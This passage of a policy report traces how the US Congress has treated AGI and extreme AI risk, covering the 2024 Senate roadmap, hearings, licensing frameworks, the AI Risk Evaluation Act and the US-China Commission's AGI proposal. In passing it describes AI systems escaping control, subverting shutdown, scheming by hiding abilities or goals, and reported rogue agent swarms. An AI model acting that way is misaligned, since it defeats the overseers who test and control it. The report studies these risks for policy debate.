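The part on the workforce comes closest to describing AGI. The senators encouraged study of the long-term effects on work as developers build "increasingly capable general-purpose AI systems" with "the potential to displace human workers". Systems that met Bengio's definition of AGI would almost certainly displace workers. But a committee that took up this item would study unemployment and retraining, and nothing in it would lead the members to the questions about AGI nine pages later.

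The senators asked committees to develop a framework for determining when an AI system would be powerful enough to classify because of the risk to national security if an adversary acquired it. They suggested modeling the framework on how the Department of Energy treats Restricted Data, the legal category for information about designing nuclear weapons and producing the material for them. Such information counts as secret from the moment someone creates it, even at a private company. If Congress treated AI the same way, a company might train a model and then be unable to sell it, or even let most of its own staff use it.

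The senators were evidently prepared to imagine AI as a strategic weapon, since nobody would propose classifying a chatbot that drafts emails. They also hedged little. In the preceding item, they asked for a framework for deciding "when, or if," to place export controls on powerful AI systems, while in the item on classification they wrote only "when", though that may be loose drafting. Both items address the danger that a rival gets hold of the system, but classification would not protect the people who built a dangerous system from the system itself.

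The roadmap's list of twelve defence spending priorities is far more ordinary, with items such as logistics, predictive maintenance, sensor data and procurement rules. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, a long commentary by a writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously, says the list "isn't looking ahead to AGI or beyond". That is fair for the list, but the item on classification, thirteen pages later, concerns a more distant future.

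### Recommendations and money

The roadmap has 85 bulleted recommendations, not counting sub-points. Some sections, such as those on elections and on privacy, make their recommendations in paragraphs instead of bullets.

| Part of the roadmap | Bulleted items |
|---|---|
| Supporting innovation | 32 |
| Workforce | 7 |
| High-impact uses | 18 |
| Elections and democracy | 0 |
| Privacy and liability | 0 |
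| Transparency, explainability and intellectual property | 9 |
| Safeguarding against AI risks | 6 |
| National security | 13 |

The count of 32 items on innovation and six on safeguards exaggerates the imbalance, because about seven of the 32 concern risk at least in part. One would fund research on transparency and security, and another would fund the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models. A third would fund work by nuclear security officials to develop ways of evaluating models. Several items on high-impact uses and national security are also about preventing harm.

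The wording is further evidence of the senators' priorities. Most of the first 24 items on innovation are about funding or building something. In the six on safeguards, the senators asked committees to "support", "investigate", "explore" or "consider" various things and to develop the framework for evaluation. They asked for legislation in only one of the six, to promote research on risk. They also wanted any risk regime to allow for "continued AI innovation", and any transparency requirements not to inhibit it. They did not ask the Appropriations Committee to check whether its spending would make AI more dangerous.

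The senators wanted more money for research on high-end AI chips, which might bring AGI closer. *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* points out that better hardware speeds up progress in AI's core capabilities. If Congress funded this research, it could be speeding up AGI while its committees were still working out how likely AGI was.

The only dollar figure in the recommendations is a target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. The senators gave no figure for safety research or the AI Safety Institute. They took the target from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, says the money was for basic and applied research, fellowships and research infrastructure across several science agencies. Congress could fund all of these without taking a view on AGI. The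 figure also predates ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022, and the senators did not recalculate it after hearing from the experts.

The senators had the experts' support for their spending target. According to their summary of the second forum, every participant agreed that the government should spend at least what the commission had recommended. The participants included Tegmark and Andreessen, who have very different views on the dangers of AI. The summary of the eighth forum records no such agreement on an amount for safety. The senators included the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of the AI Safety Institute, in their list but did not specify an amount for it.

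The roadmap is unclear about when funding should reach $32 billion. The commission had proposed $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after that, but this schedule appears only in the appendix. In the recommendations, the senators wanted to reach $32 billion "as soon as possible", using emergency appropriations, which fall outside the regular annual budget, to close the gap. The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap* interprets this as by 2026, while *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* suggests that the senators might want the full amount at once. It also criticizes them for listing many things to buy without saying how much each would cost.

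### Critics who wanted more on catastrophic risk

The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for policies against catastrophic risk, published *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) the next day. The center objected that "the roadmap has no destination". Tegmark applauded the senators for taking an important step but wanted "more action as soon as possible", and he thought the United States was already far behind Europe.

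In June, his organisation, the Future of Life Institute (2024), expanded on this point. It argued that companies were improving AI much faster than Congress makes laws, so leaving the details to committees might delay legislation until it was "too late for effective policy intervention". It then made its own recommendations, including some on AGI.

Schumer had already answered the general complaint by saying, as Frazier reports, that the roadmap was meant to inform the committees, which he hoped would have bipartisan bills ready to pass by the end of the year. His answer has some merit. If the four senators had tried to settle the dispute between Ng and Bourgon, they might have published nothing. Another reply comes from *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, whose writer shares the critics' fears. It notes that existential risk got little time in the forums but welcomes the proposed money for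 NIST, which was doing much of the government's real safety work with too little funding.

Schumer's defence explains why the roadmap contains no AGI bill, but not why it sets no deadline, names no committee and provides no budget for studying AGI. The senators could have included all three without settling anything. The institute's worry about delay proved justified. The first statute to order work on AGI, which assigned that work to the Pentagon, became law nineteen months after the roadmap.

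### Critics who wanted more on present harms

Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected early reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* and found some praise from industry but very little from civil society. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had taken part in the innovation forum, expressed "disappointment and sadness". According to Frazier, the American Civil Liberties Union criticised the senators for neglecting civil rights and civil liberties, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group, found too little on competition and oversight. Other civil society groups responded with a "shadow report", objecting that the roadmap neglected present harms.

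In *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024), the privacy group EPIC called the document a roadmap for developing AI but not a meaningful one "to actually regulate AI". It blamed the assumption that adopting AI is good and inevitable, which it thought had kept the senators from engaging with criticism.

The roadmap devoted 18 items to high-impact uses of AI, such as housing, finance and health care. The senators wrote that existing civil rights and consumer laws must apply to AI, and that where the law requires a clear understanding of how a system works, an opaque one "may be unacceptable". They also supported a comprehensive federal privacy law. A regulator who strictly enforced such rules could make it hard for a bank to use a lending model it can't explain.

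EPIC's complaint is nevertheless fairly well founded. The senators acknowledged only that "some have concerns" about harmful bias, even though participants in the fourth forum had told them it was already happening. They wanted new requirements for high-risk uses only "if necessary" and case by case.

People who worry about extinction and people who worry about discrimination often compete for lawmakers' attention, but both mainly complained that the roadmap offered plenty of encouragement and almost no obligations. Some participants in the eighth forum had argued that dealing with short-term harms would help build the institutions needed to deal with long-term ones. In the summer of 2024, the two groups could probably have supported many of the same testing requirements.

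### The defenders

Young called the roadmap the "most comprehensive and impactful" set of bipartisan AI recommendations the legislative branch had ever issued, according to the senators' press release, reprinted in Giant FM's *Following Historic AI Insight Forums Over the Past Year*. It may well have been the most comprehensive, but nobody could have known its impact when it was published.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* credits the senators with having "carefully balanced" the good and bad outcomes of AI. The roadmap's introduction does give benefits and risks about equal space, but its funding proposals are much less balanced. Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy*, a law firm's summary, more accurately describes an "overarching focus on innovation and federal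 investment".

Business groups were pleased with the roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, noted that many of its recommendations matched ones the Chamber had long championed. The Chamber's support does not make these ideas bad, although critics could take the overlap as proof that the senators had listened mainly to industry. One of Richards's examples is a national research resource that would give academics and small firms access to computing power.

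Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity specialist at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, defended the roadmap's approach, telling Frazier that she approved of regulating "the specific capabilities of certain types of systems" rather than proxies such as computing power. Such a rule would burden only models that can do something dangerous. She seems to have overlooked the senators' suggestion that committees use proxies where tests are inadequate. Tests for the most dangerous capabilities were still immature in 2024, so such a law might have had to rely on proxies for some time.

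In the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer said Congress had faced a choice between watching from the sidelines and making a bipartisan effort to "enhance but also regulate this technology before it was too late". He then met the committee chairs and urged them to produce legislation. His list of aims in the Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs* begins with promoting innovation, widening access to AI, addressing harmful bias and deepfakes, and protecting workers.

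## Senate hearings and frameworks on extreme AI risk

When the four senators asked committees to look into AGI in their May 2024 roadmap, one Senate subcommittee had been hearing about it for a year. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy, technology and the law, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. They held their first hearing on AI on 16 May 2023, four months before the first Insight Forum. Unlike the forums, it was public, and the witnesses testified under oath.

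### What the witnesses said about AGI

Near the start of the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asked him what his biggest nightmare was. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI, pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear, which Marcus did not think was unemployment. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction, although the remark Blumenthal had quoted was plainly about that.

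Altman brought up AGI later, when Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that anyone could design a licence for such a vast technology. He answered that he wanted licences for the approach to AGI, rather than for what models could do in 2023. He said this "may take a long time", though he wasn't sure. Near the end of the hearing he said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away. Neither remark gave a date, and the two are compatible, since a system can be much more capable than GPT-4 without being AGI.

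Marcus supposed that AGI might take 50 years to arrive. He thought that existing systems were unreliable and bad at planning and reasoning, and that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. Asked about machines that improve themselves, he said that much more of this could happen in two years or in twenty. This is in slight tension with his 50-year figure, because a machine that could substantially improve itself might well bring AGI sooner.

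Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not mention AGI. She called AI "just a tool" and wanted Congress to regulate its uses. Of the thirteen senators who attended, only Hirono used the term AGI. Most of the others asked about elections, copyright, privacy or jobs.

The second set of witnesses, on 25 July 2023, was much more alarmed. Blumenthal said that people fixed on the "science fiction image" of a device out of control, and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced those fears. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists only five senators as present.

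Yoshua Bengio told senators that he and many other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be "within a few years or decades". He later told the eighth Insight Forum much the same. The short end of that range worried him because he thought five years was too little time to prepare.

Stuart Russell told the subcommittee that AGI was the stated goal of his field and that many researchers now saw it "on the horizon". He put its cash value at no less than $14 quadrillion, which he described as a magnet pulling everyone forward. That figure is a reason to expect companies to keep trying, but it is little evidence of how soon they will succeed. In his written testimony, which his research centre published in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), he asked how people could keep power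 over entities that "will eventually become more powerful than us".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described bias and misinformation as short-term risks, misuse of AI for science and engineering as a medium-term risk, and truly autonomous models that might threaten humanity as a long-term risk. His opening remarks concentrated on the medium term. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity specialists studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps in making one require knowledge that can't be found in textbooks or through Google, and the specialists found that existing models could supply part of it, though unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years.

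Amodei's forecast was easier for legislators to use than Bengio's or Russell's because it concerned one ability, included a date, and didn't require them to believe in AGI to act on it. But it didn't address whether people could control AGI at all, which was the problem Bengio and Russell had come to discuss.

The subcommittee returned to AGI on 17 September 2024, four months after the roadmap. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators that the leading companies treated AGI as an entirely serious goal and that the public had not grasped this. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's technical staff, thought that AGI might arrive in as little as three years. Toner was describing what people inside the companies believed, and they could be wrong about the date. But their sincerity undercuts the suspicion that talk of AGI is only marketing.

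### The argument over licences

At the May 2023 hearing, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, argued for licensing by comparing AI to nuclear power. Nobody can build a nuclear plant, he noted, without a licence from a commission that can also revoke it. Altman agreed and proposed that a new agency license any effort above a certain level of capability, that models pass set safety tests before release, and that independent auditors check the results. One of the tests would be whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

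Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked where the threshold would be set. Altman said that the computing power behind a model would be the easiest test, but a list of capabilities would be more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for the list, Altman named the ability to change a person's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create new biological agents. Marcus wanted a process closer to drug approval, in which a developer would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before 100 million people got it.

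Montgomery objected that existing regulators could already act in their own fields, and that waiting for a new agency might slow them down. Chris Coons of Delaware replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono raised a harder problem for Montgomery's approach of regulating AI by use, which is difficult when the same system can do almost anything, from writing a joke to helping with election fraud.

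Even supporters of an agency saw risks in creating one. Altman warned that it might slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, or burden small firms with rules that only a company like his could afford to follow. Marcus feared that it would do little except keep small firms out. Ng and Casado later made the same complaint at the eighth forum.

Hawley was the most sceptical senator on the subject. He said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and asked why Congress should not just let injured people sue. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade or more, and that existing law had no good way of dealing with mass-produced misinformation. For extreme risks, the threat of a lawsuit also restrains a company only if it expects both itself and the courts to survive, and it does nothing for the victims of a pandemic until they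 are ill or dead. Hawley's proposal is a sensible supplement to safety rules, but it can't replace them.

Blumenthal, a former federal prosecutor who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies and "you guys will run circles around them" if it did not pay for scientific expertise. By July he had nevertheless decided that some kind of regulatory body was necessary. He wanted it to do research as well as write rules, so the government would have countermeasures against systems that escape control.

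The framework that he and Hawley published in September 2023 combined their two approaches. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test its models before release and report incidents. People harmed by AI would be able to sue, and companies would not be protected by Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The senators also proposed strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to address Hawley's worry about capture.

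The framework did not name AGI, but a regime that covers GPT-4 would also cover anything more powerful. This was much broader than what Altman had asked for, since GPT-4 was already on sale and he had wanted licences only for what came later. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, lists the witnesses at the subcommittee's next hearing, on 12 September, as Brad Smith of Microsoft, William Dally of Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog. The first Insight Forum met the following day, so the senators who attended already had a bipartisan licensing plan to consider, but they did not adopt it in the roadmap.

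### Four risks and a computing threshold

Four other senators tried to influence the roadmap directly. On 16 April 2024, the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King wrote to the leaders of the AI Working Group and enclosed their own framework. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024) confirms the date. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a press release from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, calls the framework the first in Congress to deal only with extreme risks from future AI. The senators invited comments until 17 May, but the roadmap came out on 15 May, before the comment period ended.

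The framework covers biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Government Technology's *Congressional Framework Would Address Extreme AI Risks* reports that the letter defined "catastrophic risks" by the same four kinds of weapon. The framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure the senators took from President Biden's executive order on AI. A model would also have to be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024).

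The second condition is a weak test of capability. It depends on how broad a model is or what its makers intend it for, and nobody would have to measure whether it can do anything dangerous. A small model that was very good at designing viruses would fall outside the framework because it had used too little computation. The senators expected officials to re-evaluate the computation threshold regularly, which would help only if they moved it quickly enough.

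Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have to report large purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would have to notify the overseer before training a model, build in safeguards against the four risks, and protect the model from theft. They would also need a tiered licence before release. A low-risk model might be released as open source, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers.

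The senators left open who the overseer should be, and gave four options:

- a new body drawn from several agencies, on the pattern of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks
- the Department of Commerce, which already housed the National Institute of Standards and Technology
- the Department of Energy, with its national laboratories and its experience of classified information
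- a new agency

The framework does not mention AGI. An AGI would almost certainly meet both conditions, but the licensing officials would then ask "only" whether the developer had built in sufficient safeguards against the four risks. They would have no grounds for holding back a system that refused to help with nerve gas but deceived its operators. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had already raised this concern with senators, but the framework would cover it only through the overseer's duty to report "unforeseen challenges and new risks" to Congress.

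MIRI, Bourgon's institute, made that criticism in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It asked the senators to add the risk that concerned it most, failure to control increasingly autonomous systems, and argued that well-meaning users could cause a catastrophe with such a system. In its full comments, MIRI (2024) was still "heartened" that senators were grappling with extreme risks at all.

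Romney and his colleagues seem to have worried more about being accused of regulating too much. Romney called the proposal a starting point for discussion and wanted safeguards "without hampering American innovation". Their main defense was that the proposal was narrow, applying only to models that did not yet exist. Inside Cybersecurity's *Key senators issue bipartisan call for Schumer's AI working group* (2024) quotes their letter as asking Congress to consider a "permanent framework" that could also serve as the basis for international coordination.

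In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire introduced a successor bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It chose the Commerce Department as the overseer and would have created an AI Safety Review Office there. Although its title emphasised dominance, the bill still aimed to protect against the same four kinds of threat. It lapsed when the Congress ended about two weeks later, and Romney retired from the Senate at the same time.

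### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject with a bill on 29 September 2025. The official text, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), starts from a bolder assumption about capability than anything in the roadmap. It speaks of AI advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", as something under way. It does not use the term AGI, but it does define "artificial superintelligence", as AI that has all of three characteristics or that someone could easily modify to have them:

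1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended settings and towards broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It has the potential to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

None of these requires superintelligence in the usual sense. The second is very close to the definition of AGI that Rounds put in his own bill two months earlier. Hawley and Blumenthal therefore use "superintelligence" to mean roughly AGI that can act on its own and might be able to rewrite itself. Words like "potential" and "plausibly" make the definition even easier to meet. Under it, officials might have to announce as superintelligence a system that most researchers would call a capable but erratic AGI.

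The bill would also define loss of control in law. The definition covers a system that subverts its shutdown mechanism or pursues goals its designers did not intend, but it also covers one that merely behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500. The bill separately, and much more narrowly, defines "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its operators by hiding its abilities or objectives.

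Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Energy would have to set up a programme to test every AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Teams of experts would attack the systems as skilled criminals might, and outside assessors would carry out some tests where feasible. The tests would produce data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, scheming and use as a weapon by an adversary. Each developer would receive a formal report on its system.

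Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum. At the minimum rate, a year of violations would cost $365 million. The largest developers could probably afford that, so the deterrent depends on how far above the minimum a court would set the fine.

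A developer complies with the bill by taking part in the testing and supplying what the department requests. Release does not depend on the results, so a company could lawfully sell a model that schemed in every test. The senators had wanted licences in 2023, but two years later they asked for evidence first and left the decision on licences to a later Congress.

The bill would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would include recommendations on licensing and on monitoring the use of AI hardware. The department would also have to help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or threaten humanity's existence, and propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization".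 Few bills with sponsors from both parties have raised the possibility of the government taking over an industry's leading companies. The bill contains no estimate of how likely superintelligence is and no test for deciding when it seems likely.

Congress would also control the computing threshold. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems the programme covers, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. In May 2023, Peter Welch of Vermont told the subcommittee that it was "impossible for Congress to keep up with the speed of technology". If he was right, the threshold may stay at 10²⁶ long after it is out of date. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

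### Objections to the bill, and the push for a vote

*Review* (2025), from the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, raises two objections. The first is that the bill would regulate developers in practice, even though it gives the Energy Department no power to do so. Developers would have to hand over information or face a heavy penalty, which the blog calls a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into an active one. This fairly describes the duty, and perhaps the sponsors' hopes, since they ask the department to recommend licensing requirements. That growth is less certain than the blog suggests, because new powers would need a new law and the existing programme has an expiry date.

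The sponsors reply in the bill's statement of purpose that they want regulatory decisions to rest on empirical testing. That should appeal to critics who think fears about AI are speculative. The programme would at least produce some of the evidence that Haven had found missing at the eighth forum.

The blog's other objection, that the bill provides no new funding, is harder to answer. Classified testing of the most advanced systems would need expensive computers and people whom AI companies are also trying to hire. Blumenthal, who put his name to the bill, had himself raised the problem of under-resourced agencies in 2023. The bill's only provision for more money is that the department's plan may recommend additional funding, and by then the testing should have been running for most of a year.

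Theft is another worry, because the bill would gather the weights of the most powerful American models in one department without specifying how officials must protect them. The Department of Energy is a reasonable choice in this respect, as Romney's group had noted, because it already handles nuclear secrets.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, and in June 2026 the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. The article links to the text of S. 2938, so this was the 2025 bill and not a new one. In the week before the article, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that their own products might threaten humanity's existence,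 and members of the House were promoting their own bills.

The two senators argued in their letter that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" on public websites had removed any remaining doubt about what such systems could do. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they added. The incidents support the case for outside testing, but they also expose a gap in the bill. Its ban on release applies when a developer gives somebody outside the company access to a system, so it would not cover an agent that breaks out while its developer is still training or testing it. The duty to take part in the testing programme begins earlier, when a developer takes steps to start training, so the department might have seen such a system beforehand, but it might not have recognised the danger.

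Solender also reported opposition from Speaker Mike Johnson, who said that Congress should "not smother American innovation", and President Trump, who called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax in a social media post. Trump also claimed that China's president had promised to do nothing to stand in the way of AI. In May 2023, when Hawley asked witnesses about a six-month pause in AI development, Blumenthal had also cited rivalry with other countries, saying that the world would not wait. But he distinguished "safeguards and protections", which he supported, from "a flat stop sign". The bill is not a stop sign in that sense, because it lets companies release whatever they like after testing. It would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

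## The US-China Commission's 2024 call for a national AGI programme

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress start a national programme to build AGI. Six months earlier, four senators had asked committees to study AGI and monitor adversaries' work on it.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* describes the commission as part of the legislative branch, with a mandate to recommend action "where appropriate". Party leaders in Congress choose its members, but none of those who served in 2024 held a seat in Congress, and no congressional committee voted on their advice. The headline of The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* wrongly attributes the proposal to Congress,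 though its text attributes it to a commission.

### The recommendation

The executive summary of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) contains 32 recommendations, ten of which the commissioners considered the most important. In the first of the ten, they asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The second would end duty-free entry for imported parcels worth less than $800. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report.

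The recommendation on AGI is about 130 words long, roughly what the senators had spent on the subject. Unlike them, the commissioners included a definition. They wrote that AGI generally means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two halves don't match. A system that equalled an average professional in every field would meet the first half and fail the second, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as most people use the term. Read literally, the commissioners wanted the government to race towards a machine that could outthink everyone in charge of it. (The trade publication MeriTalk quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass".)

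The first of the two powers the commission proposed was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress normally appropriates money a year at a time, so an agency can't easily promise to keep paying a company for a data centre for four years. The commission did not suggest an amount, a lead agency or a deadline.

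The second power was a "DX rating" for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority ratings that the Pentagon can attach to orders, and the Pentagon usually reserves it for a few top defence programmes. A supplier has to fill a DX-rated order before any other. If a hospital and an AGI contractor both ordered the same model of electrical transformer, the contractor would get it first, even if the hospital had ordered months earlier. The "ecosystem" could include chips, servers, cooling equipment and power lines, so many customers might have to wait.

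The original Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a secret US Army programme. The commission's version looks more like a very large procurement contract with companies that were already trying to build AGI. The commission did not say who would own the result or whether the companies would have to stop selling their most advanced models to the public.

### The evidence about China

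*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the third chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report, recommends a national AGI programme near its front, but its analysis of chips, computing power and Chinese language models never mentions AGI. The case for a race is strongest if China is also pursuing AGI, and this chapter is where readers would look for evidence of that.

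The chapter gives plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI. Two months after a Google program beat China's best player at the board game Go in May 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. State-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 may have reached $197.5 billion. In 2023, government departments set a target of raising national computing power by half within two years. But a government could want all of this without believing in AGI. For example, the "AI+" initiative that China's premier announced in 2024 aims to bring digital technology into traditional industries.

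The commission also judged that the United States was ahead in most of what AI requires. The chapter cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. The commission thought China was unlikely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips on its own with current technology. The chairman of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind in AI development. By June some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly matched GPT-4 on some measures, but GPT-4 was by then 15 months old.

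Some of the evidence counts against a state-led race. Ngor Luong of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who gave the commission written testimony, had studied China's "guidance funds", which combine public and private money to invest in strategic industries. She and two colleagues found that most of them "fail to live up to their ambitions", for reasons including unrealistic goals, incompetent managers and a lack of market discipline. The head of Baidu, a Chinese search company, complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. American officials choosing which companies count as "leading" could make similar mistakes. But state programmes sometimes work, and the commission gives China's first atomic bomb, in 1964, as one example.

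The chapter makes a much better case for protecting the American lead than for a crash AGI programme. It cites reports that state-linked Chinese organisations had rented restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon and other cloud services. An AGI programme would not stop that. The commission's separate export-control recommendations, such as hiring more experts and enforcement agents, address technology leakage more directly.

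The report covers developments only up to 11 October 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, which made the American lead look much less secure. The release made the commission's urgency easier to understand, though it was not evidence that the Chinese government had an AGI programme.

### The critics and the commissioners' defence

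The journalist Garrison Lovely responded on the day the report came out with *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, in which he called the evidence "threadbare" and objected to a "militarized race" to superintelligent AI. He also repeated a social media remark that it was telling the commission hadn't called for an Apollo Project. The Apollo programme was also a race against a rival, but it was public and didn't produce a weapon.

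Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the recommendation to Reuters by arguing that, historically, countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". The report makes the same point about technologies that favour the first mover. The argument is serious because, if a small lead in AGI were decisive, waiting for proof of a Chinese programme might leave the US too far behind. Helberg was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon and might have profited from the programme, but eleven other commissioners also voted for the report.

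Two of them, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) the following February. Axios noted that both parties were eager to outcompete China and that neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned to regulate AI much. A proposal to fund AI companies fit those priorities better than one to license them.

The defence depends on three assumptions that the commissioners did not argue for. One is that AGI is near enough to race towards. They gave no date or probability, but if AGI were 50 years away, as Gary Marcus had supposed in 2023, there would be little reason to give it priority for electrical transformers in 2025.

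The commission also assumed that enough funding would produce AGI. When the Manhattan Project began, physicists had already split the uranium atom and had good reason to think that a chain reaction was possible. No one had a comparable theory of AGI, and Stuart Russell had told senators in 2023 that several pieces of the puzzle were still unknown. In the commission's favour, the scaling laws that Kaplan had cited to senators suggested that more spending would very probably produce more capable systems, though not necessarily one that surpasses the sharpest minds at everything.

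The assumption about control is the weakest. The recommendation uses the word "acquiring", which suits equipment such as a submarine but may not suit a system that could have goals of its own. It includes no safety research, testing or conditions for stopping, and competitors in a race have a reason to skimp on all of these. If Bengio and Russell are right about loss of control, reaching AGI first could be as dangerous for the United States as reaching it second. The proposed programme would also have determined how quickly other agencies had to address safety, which weakens the possible reply that the commission's subject was China and that safety could be left to those agencies.

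### What became of the proposal

Thirteen months after the Commission's call, Congress passed its first statute naming AGI, but it had not enacted anything like the proposed programme. The statute ordered a Pentagon steering committee, a much more cautious step than a race to acquire AGI.

*Two Loops* (March 2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, repeats the commission's earlier definition of AGI in a list of key concepts. But it mainly warns that freely available "open" models let Chinese firms use the industrial data from China's factories with less computing power. Chip controls might therefore fail to stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing, and building AGI first would not necessarily stop it either.

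### The House China committee's hearing of June 2025

The Manhattan Project comparison came up again on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee can investigate and make recommendations but cannot send bills to the House floor. The official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), lists 16 members as present. Four of them used the terms AGI or superintelligence, compared with one of the 13 senators at Altman's hearing two years earlier.

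Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue dominance in AI "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". He thought the first country to reach artificial superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century. Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, called AI "the Manhattan Project of our generation". Neither man mentioned the commission, so they may not have got the idea from its report. Torres also compared the contest to the race against Nazi Germany for the bomb, though Germany turned out to be much further behind than the Americans had feared.

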